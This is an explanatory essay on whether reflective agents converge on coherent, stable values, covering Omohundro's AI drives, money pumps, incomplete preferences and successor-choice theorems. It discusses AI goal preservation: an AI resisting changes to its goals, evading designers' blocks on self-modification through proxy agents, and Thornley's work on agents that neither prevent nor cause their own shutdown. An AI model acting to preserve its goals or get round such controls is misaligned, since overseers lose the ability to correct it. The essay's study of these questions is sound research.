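# Does self-knowledge push an agent toward coherent and stable values?

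## The argument and the terms it uses

A reflective agent has a model of itself and can use it to evaluate itself, change itself, or choose what will later act in its place. People are reflective agents to a limited degree. Since the 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have asked what would happen to the preferences of an agent that could do this thoroughly, even rewriting its own program. The best-known answer is that it would find and remove conflicts among its preferences, then protect the remaining preferences from change. This answer takes its mathematics and most of its vocabulary from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

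An everyday case has most of the same parts. A woman is saving for a flat. Each payday she moves £300 into a savings account, and two weeks later she pays a £15 penalty to withdraw it for a weekend by the sea. After six months she reads through her bank statements. She sees that she will do the same next month, and that she has spent £90 on penalties, which went toward neither the flat nor the weekends. So she decides how many weekends a year are worth delaying the flat for, and sets aside the money for them. She moves the rest into an account that locks it for two years, because she doesn't trust her future self to leave it alone.

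### Preferences as numbers

An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen. Its self-model is the part of the world model that represents the agent itself, including its preferences and future behaviour. The saver's forecast that she will empty the account again comes from her self-model.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. Most choices are between gambles and not between certain outcomes, so the theory also needs expected utility: the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble L that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

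EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers come from the agent's own choices among gambles. If the saver ranks the flat highest and having neither the flat nor the weekend lowest, these outcomes get 1 and 0. The weekend's number is the chance of the flat, with nothing otherwise, that she would consider exactly as good as a certain weekend. If that chance is 30 per cent, the weekend gets 0.3. A plan with an even chance of the flat or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so by her own preferences she should take it over the certain weekend. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every number by ten and adding five would not change her choices. The probabilities can be objective chances, as they were for the theory's founders, or the agent's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* leaves that choice open.

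Not every set of preferences yields such numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a suitable utility function exists exactly when the agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
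- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing, C, into both.

In a reference entry on the theorem, Demski explains independence as the rule that if A is at least as good as B, replacing B with A in a gamble cannot make the gamble worth less.

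Preferences are coherent if they satisfy these axioms, so that one utility function can represent them. Coherent preferences can still conflict. Someone who wants both a flat and weekends by the sea is coherent if she has a settled rate of exchange between the two, even if she regrets the weekends she gives up. The axioms also don't restrict what an agent may want. A person who cares only about other people's happiness can satisfy all four, and so can a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips. The theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but not that the agent stores or consults one.

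### The argument in six steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent models itself, including its preferences and what it will do later.
2. It can change itself, or it can choose its successors: a rewritten version of itself, a copy, or some other agent that it builds.
3. It judges any such change by the preferences it has now.
4. It sees that conflicts among those preferences cost it something, by the standard of those same preferences.
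5. So it removes the conflicts, and its preferences become coherent.
6. So it protects the result, because a later self with different preferences would bring about less of what it wants now.

The argument in this form goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also gave a ten-minute version as a talk in March 2008, and the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), presents the reasoning in order. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

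Omohundro derives the self-model from the stakes of self-modification. A robot that makes its algorithms more efficient will play better chess for the rest of its existence, but if it botches the edit and slightly shifts its own goal, it may behave badly for just as long. It therefore has to be careful, which requires detailed knowledge of what it is editing. On this account, a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire a self-model, so nobody has to build one in. Omohundro is equally sure that the system will be able to modify itself. Designers might block its access to its own code or give it a revulsion against changing itself, but he expects an intelligent system to treat either measure as a problem to solve, for instance by building a proxy agent to run the computations it is not allowed to run itself.

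The system must then work out its goals, which programmers may have left implicit in an algorithm. In a passage from the 2008 paper, quoted at the start of the forum discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, Omohundro argues for making them explicit because future modifications are unlikely to preserve objectives that exist only in the structure of a complex program. He concludes that the system will write its goals down as a utility function, because realistic goals compete (a robot that plays both chess and checkers must weigh one against the other) and a utility function specifies how to weigh them. The six steps don't require this. As one participant in that discussion pointed out, an agent might build a successor with the same goals without ever spelling them out, much as one can construct a composite number without listing its factors.

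Omohundro illustrates the harm of conflicting preferences with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. These preferences violate transitivity, so the traveller can circle the three cities indefinitely, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere they consider better. Other agents can exploit such preferences with a money pump, a series of trades that the victim accepts one by one but that leave it worse off by its own preferences. In Omohundro's view, markets and natural selection penalise this kind of irrationality, but only where a competitor is already exploiting it. A system that examines its own structure can look for every weakness it might have, and it has an incentive to remove each one if doing so doesn't take too many resources. The limit of this process is an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action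 with the highest expected utility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expressed the same idea geometrically by describing rational systems as a kind of "attracting surface" in the space of systems that improve themselves.

The last part of the argument explains why an agent would protect its utility function. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against everything it used to care about. This future is very bad by the agent's original values, so the agent has reason to prevent such a change. He allows a few exceptions, which he regards as odd cases.

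Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, separate the claim that an AI could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. They regard the first as nearly certain, but think the second depends on extra assumptions that Omohundro does not state. They also offer a more charitable reading, in which he describes a simplified agent, as supply and demand curves describe simplified people. A designer could then ask where a particular system departs from the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. That seems fair, because the 2008 talk gives reasons and examples but does not prove that a system of any particular design would follow this reasoning to its conclusion.

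### Three conclusions that look like one

A short version of the argument is that smart systems converge on their values. This can mean that each system settles on values of its own, or that different systems come to share the same values. The first could happen without the second. A chess robot and a paperclip machine could both settle fully and permanently on their own values and still have no more in common than before.

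Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, wrote that self-improvement causes systems to "converge on an architecture". The architecture consists of a utility function, a set of beliefs, and a procedure for choosing the best action given both. Two systems can share this architecture and still assign opposite utilities to the same outcomes, but Omohundro's wording makes it easy to confuse a shared architecture with shared values.

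There are three separate conclusions here. Coherence means that an agent's preferences come to satisfy the four axioms. Goal stability means that its utility function stays the same over time. Convergence between agents means that agents with different starting values come to hold the same ones. Any of these can be true without the others. If the traveller above keeps the same circular preferences for forty years, those preferences are stable but incoherent. A person who adopted a new set of preferences every birthday, each satisfying the axioms, would always be coherent but would have no stable goals. Two travellers could also converge on the same circular preferences without either becoming coherent.

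Goal stability also differs from goal preservation, which is the agent's effort to prevent changes to its present utility function. An agent can make that effort and fail, while a simple program that nobody edits keeps its goal without any effort.

Two further terms describe an agent's attitude to successors like itself. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it approves of a successor that is like itself in that respect. It is reflectively stable in that respect if it would choose only such successors, which is a stronger condition. The standard example of an agent that meets the first condition but not the second is a satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected utility clears a certain threshold. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser, since it expects the maximiser's actions to clear the threshold too. A paperclip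 maximiser ordinarily approves only of successors that maximise paperclips, so it is reflectively stable in its wish for paperclips. A smoker who would gladly take a pill to end her craving is not even reflectively consistent with respect to the craving, though she may be with respect to her love for her children.

### Which steps support which conclusion

Coherence follows from steps 1 to 5. The agent can notice a conflict because it has a self-model, and can address it because it has the power to change itself. Its motive is to avoid the loss in step 4, which must be a loss by the agent's own preferences, since step 3 gives it no other standard.

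Goal stability rests on step 6, which in turn depends on steps 2 and 3. Strictly, step 6 shows only that the agent will try to preserve its goals, so stability also requires that the effort succeed. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an AI to improve itself haphazardly at first, perhaps with some drift in its values, until it is smart enough for "guaranteed self-improvement", when its values freeze forever. In his account, this guarantee turns goal preservation into goal stability.

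Steps 5 and 6 are also in tension. The agent edits its preferences in step 5 and resists edits in step 6, and both are justified on the grounds that it judges changes by its current preferences. If those preferences conflict, they may not determine how to resolve the conflict. The saver's wish for a flat favours the locked account, but her wish for the sea does not. The six steps alone do not determine how she should resolve this, or whether doing so counts as keeping her old values or replacing them.

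None of the six steps implies that different agents will converge, because each step compares a single agent with its own later versions. If anything, steps 3 and 6 count against convergence. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any property that has several possible settings, where an agent with any one of them wants to keep it. (His agents choose only designs like themselves, so in the terms above they are reflectively stable as well as consistent.) His main example is the utility function. In the Arbital article's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it stop wanting paperclips, for the same kind of reason. Neither would find anything to correct, however closely it examined itself. Expecting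 the two to end up agreeing requires a further premise, for example that a better world model changes what an agent values as well as what it believes, and changes those values in the same direction for every agent.

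## Whether an agent that sees its own inconsistency has reason to remove it

In steps 4 and 5 of the argument, an agent sees that its conflicting preferences leave it worse off by its own standard, so it removes the conflict. The money pump is the usual support for both steps. It helps to work through one with actual prices before asking what it proves.

### A money pump with prices

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) uses the example of a shopper who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and who prefers any fruit to none. Suppose she starts with an apple and £7. She would pay 20p to swap an apple for a quince, 10p to swap a quince for a pear, and 5p to swap a pear for an apple. A trader offers her the three swaps in turn.

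| Swap | Price | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Apple for quince | 20p | A quince and £6.80 |
| Quince for pear | 10p | A pear and £6.70 |
| Pear for apple | 5p | An apple and £6.65 |

After one round, she has her apple back and 35p less. After twenty rounds, she still has an apple but has spent the £7 in her purse. If a shop sells fruit at 35p apiece, she could have bought twenty more pieces with that money, and she wanted all of them. Even if the prices were much lower, each round would cost her the sum of the three prices, as long as she was willing to pay something for each swap.

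No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to the apple than to the pear, to the pear than to the quince, and to the quince than to the apple.

### What self-inspection adds

On Omohundro's account, competitors exploit only the flaws they find. The shopper who loses money to the fruit trader may learn that her preferences among fruits form a cycle. She may have a similar cycle among holidays or pension plans that nobody has noticed, and competition gives her no reason to fix it. With a good enough self-model, she could find that cycle before losing money to it, by working out what she would choose in trades that no one has offered her yet.

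Under Omohundro's proviso that the repair must not cost too much, an agent should remove an inconsistency only if the expected benefit outweighs the cost. If the shopper thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she will ever meet a trader who would take the whole £7, her expected loss from the flaw is 7p. She shouldn't spend more than that on finding and fixing it.

AI Impacts gives a rough list of conditions that must hold before an inconsistency in an agent's preferences leads the agent to change without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss from the inconsistency must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The prospect of that loss must also move the agent towards coherence rather than towards something else.

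Steps 1 and 2 of the argument assume that the agent can detect inconsistencies in its preferences and change those preferences. Detecting them is harder than the fruit example suggests. An agent with a hundred goods has 4,950 pairs to compare, even before considering gambles, and its preferences may not be stored as a list it can read.

The chance of loss is often small. To exploit the shopper, a trader has to know her preferences, own the right fruit and keep coming back. There are also easier ways to take her money, such as lying about the fruit, and coherent preferences would not protect her from those. Company boards offer a rough test of how much cyclic preferences hurt a competitor. Even if three directors each rank a factory, a warehouse and a shop consistently, a majority can prefer the factory to the warehouse, the warehouse to the shop, and the shop to the factory. Many boards in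 competitive industries still vote by majority, so either rivals seldom profit from such cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the loss.

The shopper can also keep her preferences and decline a trade. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, can predict her own choices, and reasons backwards. Once she had the pear she would buy the apple, so accepting the pear means ending up with an apple and 35p less. She would rather have the quince at a cost of 20p, so she will decline the pear. She also prefers the quince at 20p to the apple she started with, so she swaps the apple for the quince and stops there. She avoids the money pump by predicting her own choices, but her preferences are still circular.

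This defence works against this sequence of offers, but a cleverer trader could design one that defeats it. Also, whichever fruit she ends up with, she could have had one she likes better. She prefers the pear she turned down to her quince, the apple she started with to the pear, and the quince to the apple.

Finally, the 35p may not be a loss. The shopper wasted it if she cares only about fruit and money, but not if she also enjoys the haggling. Similarly, the traveller who circles Memphis, New York and Chicago might love trains, in which case the traveller got what they wanted from the tickets.

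### Whether the loss favours coherence

Suppose she does care only about fruit and money, and sees the loss coming. Katja Grace, primary author of the AI Impacts page, has asked whether an agent in this position has any more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

The 35p looks wasted when the shopper compares the start of a round with its end, but she judged each of the three swaps she spent it on to be worth its price. Her preferences therefore support both a bad verdict on the round and a good one, and it isn't obvious why she should change her preferences because of the bad verdict and ignore the good one. As AI Impacts notes, she might even welcome the loss, because it bought three swaps she wanted.

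An agent that uses its inconsistent preferences to decide whether to reform them can justify either answer, much as a person can prove anything from a contradiction. Someone who considers an apple exactly as good as £1, and also exactly as good as £2, can infer that £1 is as good as £2. By repeating the exchange, she can make almost any two sums equivalent. She can then conclude that reforming her preferences is worth a fortune, or that it is worth nothing.

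The same difficulty appears when the shopper tries to repair her fruit preferences. Suppose she reverses the weakest one, her 5p preference for apples over pears. She still values pears 10p above quinces and quinces 20p above apples, so she will now pay 30p to swap an apple for a pear. Her old preference valued the pear 5p below the apple, so by that preference she loses 35p. If she instead reverses her preference for quinces over apples, she will pay 15p to swap a quince for an apple, which she used to value 20p less, so the loss is again 35p. Reversing her preference for pears over quinces gives the same figure, so every repair looks as bad, by the old preference it reverses, as one turn of the pump.

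Repair still has an advantage. The repaired shopper makes her mistaken swap once and then keeps the pear, while the unrepaired shopper can lose 35p a round until she has nothing left. Even by the old standard, she does better to repair her preferences if she expects the trader to take her through the cycle of swaps several times for each apple she owns, though not if she expects never to meet the trader. She has to compare whole sequences of trades to work this out, so an agent that judged each swap separately could not do it. The answer to Grace's question therefore depends on the agent's circumstances and how it plans, which the money pump does not specify.

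### Any behaviour fits some utility function

All of this assumed that the shopper's utility function ranges over fruit and money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that without that assumption, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other (as reported by AI Impacts).

Constructing such a function takes no skill. Write down what the agent does in every situation it could face, and call the list its policy. Then, for each possible history h of the world, set

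u(h) = 1 if the agent follows its policy at every point in h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent gets an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, by following its policy, so it counts as an expected utility maximiser. The shopper's policy is to pay 20p, then 10p, then 5p, and start again, and this function gives the highest utility to following that policy even if the shopper ends up with no money. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches also counts as an expected utility maximiser in this sense.

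The point damages the argument in two places. If every behaviour is compatible with coherence, knowing only that an agent is coherent does not help predict what it will do, or even whether it will pursue anything people would recognise as a goal. And if the shopper's utility function ranges over histories in this way, she has lost nothing by going round the cycle, so there is no loss to support step 4.

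One reply is to restrict in advance what the utility function may range over. If only the fruit and money that the shopper ends up with can count, then going round in circles is a loss, and no assignment of utilities can make it rational. But this conclusion depends mostly on the restriction, which does not follow from the four axioms. The restriction can also be too narrow. A designer might want a trading program to make a profit without ever lying to a customer. That goal is coherent, but the program's utility function has to range over its own actions as well as its bank balance.

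Another reply appeals to simplicity. The function u(h) above is as long as a complete description of the agent, while "more fruit, more money" fits on one line. If the systems people build tend to have short utility functions, the perverse examples become unlikely. But that premise is an empirical guess about how people will build them, and it doesn't follow from the theory.

The most useful answer seems to come from AI Impacts, which considers what agents care about to begin with. If an agent is willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, resolving that inconsistency is far more likely to make it settle on twelve than to make it care about an exact sequence of trades or something unrelated. Real systems with anything like preferences will probably begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Becoming more coherent would leave them pursuing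 the same things with less waste, which tends to make an agent more effective. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans, expanding one week and cutting everything but its core business the next, makes little progress on any of them.

AI Impacts concludes that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. It leaves open how strong this pressure is and allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. It offers no measurements and presents its claims about where reform leads as plausible hypotheses. This conclusion is much weaker than Omohundro's picture of rational systems as an attracting surface, but it is about as much as the money pump with three fruits can support.

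### Options that an agent cannot rank

The shopper's preferences can't all fit into one ranking. An agent can also leave some pairs of options unranked, which violates the axiom of completeness. Much of the recent dispute is about whether an agent has any reason to satisfy that axiom.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, explains the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) by asking what happens when one option gets slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in her preferences, which, unlike indifference, can survive small improvements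 to either option. If forced to choose, she may pick arbitrarily, but that doesn't show that the two are equally good to her.

Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with one dollar less. She prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. A dealer offers to exchange it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A, she may accept. The dealer then offers A-minus for B, and since she doesn't prefer B, she may accept again. She now has the egg and one dollar less, although she knew both offers in advance and could have kept A. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated because another available strategy is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

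The egg's owner is in a better position than the fruit shopper, however. The shopper wanted each swap, so she could stop only by acting against a preference. The egg's owner wanted neither exchange, so her preferences permitted the loss but did not require it. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to take any option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once she has given up A, the rule forbids A-minus, so she keeps the album. She does not prefer A-minus to the album, so she can follow the rule without acting against a preference.

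Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule forbids Y, so the agent must choose Z. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. But an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would not have turned X down. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences of trades.

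An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences, and so fail to be an expected utility maximiser, without being open to this kind of loss. Thornley thinks this undermines the claim that theorems show any agent to be at risk of pursuing dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Writers on AI had repeated that claim for about fifteen years. He reviews the theorems that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the later ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to a utility function and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley traces the error to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claimed to derive expected utility maximisation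 from avoiding vulnerabilities. He thinks Omohundro overlooked continuity and completeness, and that overlooking completeness led him to treat an absence of cycles as a full ranking.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which need further premises. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022, with one for each axiom, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson's pump for completeness relies on a principle of separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this principle, the owner of the egg should ignore that she once had A. Thornley replies that the question is what capable artificial agents will do, not what Gustafsson thinks they ought to do, and that an agent may well remember what it gave up if remembering benefits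 it.

A commenter on Thornley's post objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify, and challenged him to describe a capable and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. The complaint about the label is fair enough, since theorems that link principles of choice to a utility function do exist. But it doesn't support the inference Thornley disputed, that an agent that avoids sure losses must maximise expected utility. The request for an example is harder to dismiss, because an agent might avoid every sure loss and still do worse than it could.

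### Completing the preferences in advance

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that it would. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences as a reasonable model of markets and committees. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw that defence and credit a colleague, Nate, with the argument that changed Wentworth's mind. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. Their committee is the two of them choosing a pizza, with these utilities:

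| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and receive a few random offers to replace it with another, which they accept only if both prefer the new one. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no shared preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even when the offers would have let them trade it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, which both would have liked to do.

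John and David can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract has to be fair to both, which depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that, without the vetoes, the pair would move from mushroom to anchovy on 10 per cent of evenings and from anchovy to pepperoni on 30 per cent. David gains 2 from each move to anchovy and loses 1 from each move to pepperoni, so on average he is 0.1 worse off (0.2 − 0.3) and won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third, each move happens on 10 per cent of evenings. The pair then eats anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often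 and pepperoni more often. David gains 0.1 on average (0.2 − 0.1), and so does John, who loses 1 on each move to anchovy and gains 2 on each move to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this case to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, as with the egg, the cheaper egg and the album. Such an agent can fill the gaps in its preferences at random in a way that moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones, as judged by its original preferences. If an agent has no such trio of options, its preferences already fit a utility function. So an agent that can bind or rewrite itself has an incentive to keep filling gaps until it is a utility maximiser.

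If this is right, it supplies what step 5 needs, a gain that an agent can see in its self-model and collect by changing itself. Wentworth and Lorell present it as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. The argument assumes that both friends expect the same offers. More awkwardly, it assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they planned while trading, one of them might accept a topping he dislikes to swap it for a better one later.

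That assumption matters because the veto is only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, and a poor one. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers is safe from the egg dealer, since it never gives up A for B. But, as Thornley had already observed of Wentworth's earlier proposal, it does badly when the second offer is an improvement. If the dealer will exchange A for B and then B for the egg plus a dollar, the agent refuses the first exchange and never gets the dollar. The contract repairs a fault in the veto rule, so an agent with a better rule might not need it.

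### A rule for agents that plan

Sami Petersen (2023) set out to prove that it would not in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. In his view, they need only satisfy Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle containing a strict preference. The fruit shopper fails this test, and the owner of the egg passes it.

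Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans, not single trades. The agent considers the available plans it finds acceptable and picks any one that no other such plan strictly beat at an earlier stage. If the dealer offers B and then A plus a dollar, the agent rejects the plan of keeping A, because another available plan ends with something it prefers. It may end with B or with A plus a dollar. If the dealer offers B and then A-minus, the agent may keep A or end with B, but it will not make both trades.

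He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its rule never permits one. Passing up a sure gain also counts as a loss. He proves that agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences who follow the rule are invulnerable under several standard accounts of planning. For agents that replan at every step, the proof under uncertainty requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He doesn't need this condition for agents that reason backwards from the end.

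An agent might avoid every loss in this way and still come to behave, after enough choices, as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it may walk to the water tomorrow. For agents that discover options they had never considered, he offers proofs for cases without chance events. The agent stays as free in its choices as before if a longer sequence of choices brings no new outcomes. New outcomes may remove some of that freedom, but if the agent's options fall into groups and it can compare options only within a group, it can still arbitrarily choose at least one option from each group. For agents that know their situation from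 the start, Petersen says that his case against trammelling is conceptual.

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This looks correct in the pizza case. If both friends do better on average under the contract than under the vetoes, a planner would reject the vetoes and adopt a plan with the contract's effects, whether or not anyone calls this completing a ranking.

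Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. An agent offered the album, the egg and the improved egg may choose the album today and the improved egg tomorrow. Strict preferences can't produce both choices. Indifference between the album and the improved egg could, but an agent with a complete ranking would then have to prefer the album to the plain egg. Petersen's agent has no such preference, and may take the plain egg when the album is the only alternative.

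Petersen and Wentworth were partly arguing about different things. Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build an AI system that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Such a system would have preferences among the futures in which someone presses the off button, and among those in which nobody does, but none between the two groups. Petersen wanted to show that the agent need not mind which group it ends up in. Wentworth cared about what the agent would do, in particular whether it would ever spend resources on getting someone to press the button or on stopping them. By the end of the exchange, his remaining doubt was whether a capable agent that follows Petersen's rule can keep a gap in its preferences that shows in its behaviour. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet formally described an agent that combined his rule with Thornley's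 other requirements.

On the narrower question of loss, Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument. An agent that finds a gap in its preferences has reason to adopt a careful rule for choosing, and once it has one, the threat of money pumps gives it no further reason to fill the gap. But the agent may still fill it. Doing so arbitrarily at the outset loses nothing by the agent's own standard, because any coherent ranking that respects its existing preferences will lead to choices it finds acceptable. Since those preferences don't settle whether to fill the gap, an ordinary practical consideration could. For instance, Thornley's rule requires the agent to keep track of the options it has turned down, which an agent with a single ranking doesn't need to do.

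## What choosing a successor shows about an agent's preferences

An agent's preferences can conflict even when no trader is around to profit from them. Suppose the director of a small theatre would rather have a certain grant of £3,000 than an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. She would also rather have a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 than a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. Each preference looks sensible on its own. She doesn't want to gamble with money she could have for certain, but if she will probably get nothing either way, she may as well try for the larger sum.

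She is about to retire and has two applicants for her job, Ruth and Omar. There is a 25 per cent chance that a foundation will offer the theatre a choice between the certain £3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of £4,000. Otherwise the theatre gets nothing.

| Successor | What they would do with the offer | The theatre's prospects when the director appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Take the certain £3,000 | A 25 per cent chance of £3,000 |
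| Omar | Take the 80 per cent chance of £4,000 | A 20 per cent chance of £4,000 (0.25 × 0.8) |

The director prefers the 20 per cent chance of £4,000, so she appoints Omar, who would turn down the certain £3,000 if he received the offer. If she had stayed another year and received the offer herself, she would have taken the £3,000, as Ruth would.

No utility function fits her preferences. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0, £4,000 a utility of 1, and £3,000 a utility of u. She prefers the certain grant to the 80 per cent chance only if u is above 0.8. She prefers the 20 per cent chance to the 25 per cent chance only if 0.2 is more than 0.25u, which means u is below 0.8. A director with u at 0.9 would choose the safer option in both cases and appoint Ruth, and one with u at 0.7 would choose the riskier option in both and appoint Omar, so either would appoint a successor like themselves.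 The retiring director violates the independence axiom, because her two long shots are 25 per cent chances of the two options in the foundation's offer. Under the axiom, as Demski states it, mixing both options with the same chance of getting nothing cannot reverse her preference.

If the director were a program that could rewrite itself, Omar would be the rewritten version. She would then have a reason to change how she chooses, even if nobody had taken her money.

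### The theorem

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* turns this kind of case into a theorem. It presents the result as a better foundation than money pumps, which work only on agents that mind losing money, and than theorems that assume from the start that the agent has a utility function.

In the theorem, a leader must appoint a successor, who then acts in a scenario selected by chance. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action, over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. The leader knows how likely each scenario is and what each candidate would do in it, so each candidate amounts to a single lottery, as Ruth and Omar did. Choosing a successor therefore also means choosing from an ordered list of lotteries.

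The post makes two assumptions about the leader. One, which it calls consequentialism, is that the leader's behaviour depends only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer. This allows odd leaders, such as one who always takes the first option, one who picks at random, or one who picks the lottery with the expected value closest to 12.

The other assumption, reflective stability, applies only when the leader can appoint a candidate who would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario. The leader's choice must then lead to the same overall result as appointing that candidate, though the successor may use different actions to get there.

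A leader who always takes the first option fails this test, because he will appoint the first applicant even when only the second would behave as he does. According to the theorem, a leader passes the test in every possible appointment if and only if he maximises expected utility.

### From stable appointments to a utility function

The proof examines the changes that a leader could have made and turned down. When the director kept the certain grant, she turned down a change that would have moved probability from £3,000 to the other two outcomes. When she chose the 20 per cent chance of £4,000, she turned down a change in the opposite direction. In percentage points, the changes were:

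| Change she turned down | Nothing | £3,000 | £4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the certain £3,000 to the 80 per cent chance of £4,000 | +20 | −100 | +80 |
| From the 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to the 25 per cent chance of £3,000 | −5 | +25 | −20 |

The lower row is the upper row divided by four, with the signs reversed. The post's first lemma is that if a stable leader turns down a change in one scenario, it does not turn down the opposite change in any other scenario, whatever the sizes of the two changes.

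To see why, suppose a league official sets handicaps for football matches and likes them close. He always picks the handicap that brings the home side's chance of winning nearest to 50 per cent. He therefore chooses 50 per cent over 60, turning down an increase of ten percentage points, and 50 over 40, turning down a decrease of ten. He needs a deputy for each of two weekends. On each weekend, a coin toss decides which of two matches goes ahead.

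| Weekend | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| May: heads, a match at 50 or 60 per cent; tails, a match at 40 or 50 per cent | Sets 50 and 50, so 50 per cent overall | Sets 50 and 40, so 45 per cent overall |
| June: heads, a match at 50 or 60 per cent; tails, a match stuck at 40 per cent | Sets 60, with the other at 40, so 50 per cent overall | Sets 50, with the other at 40, so 45 per cent overall |

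In May the first applicant behaves as the official would, and in June the second does. But the official faces the same list on both weekends, 50 per cent and then 45 per cent. If his behaviour depends only on the list, he must treat the two weekends alike, so at least one appointee will act differently from how he would have acted himself. By his own rule he picks 50 per cent both times. In June he therefore appoints a deputy who makes the heads match lopsided, although the other applicant would have made it even.

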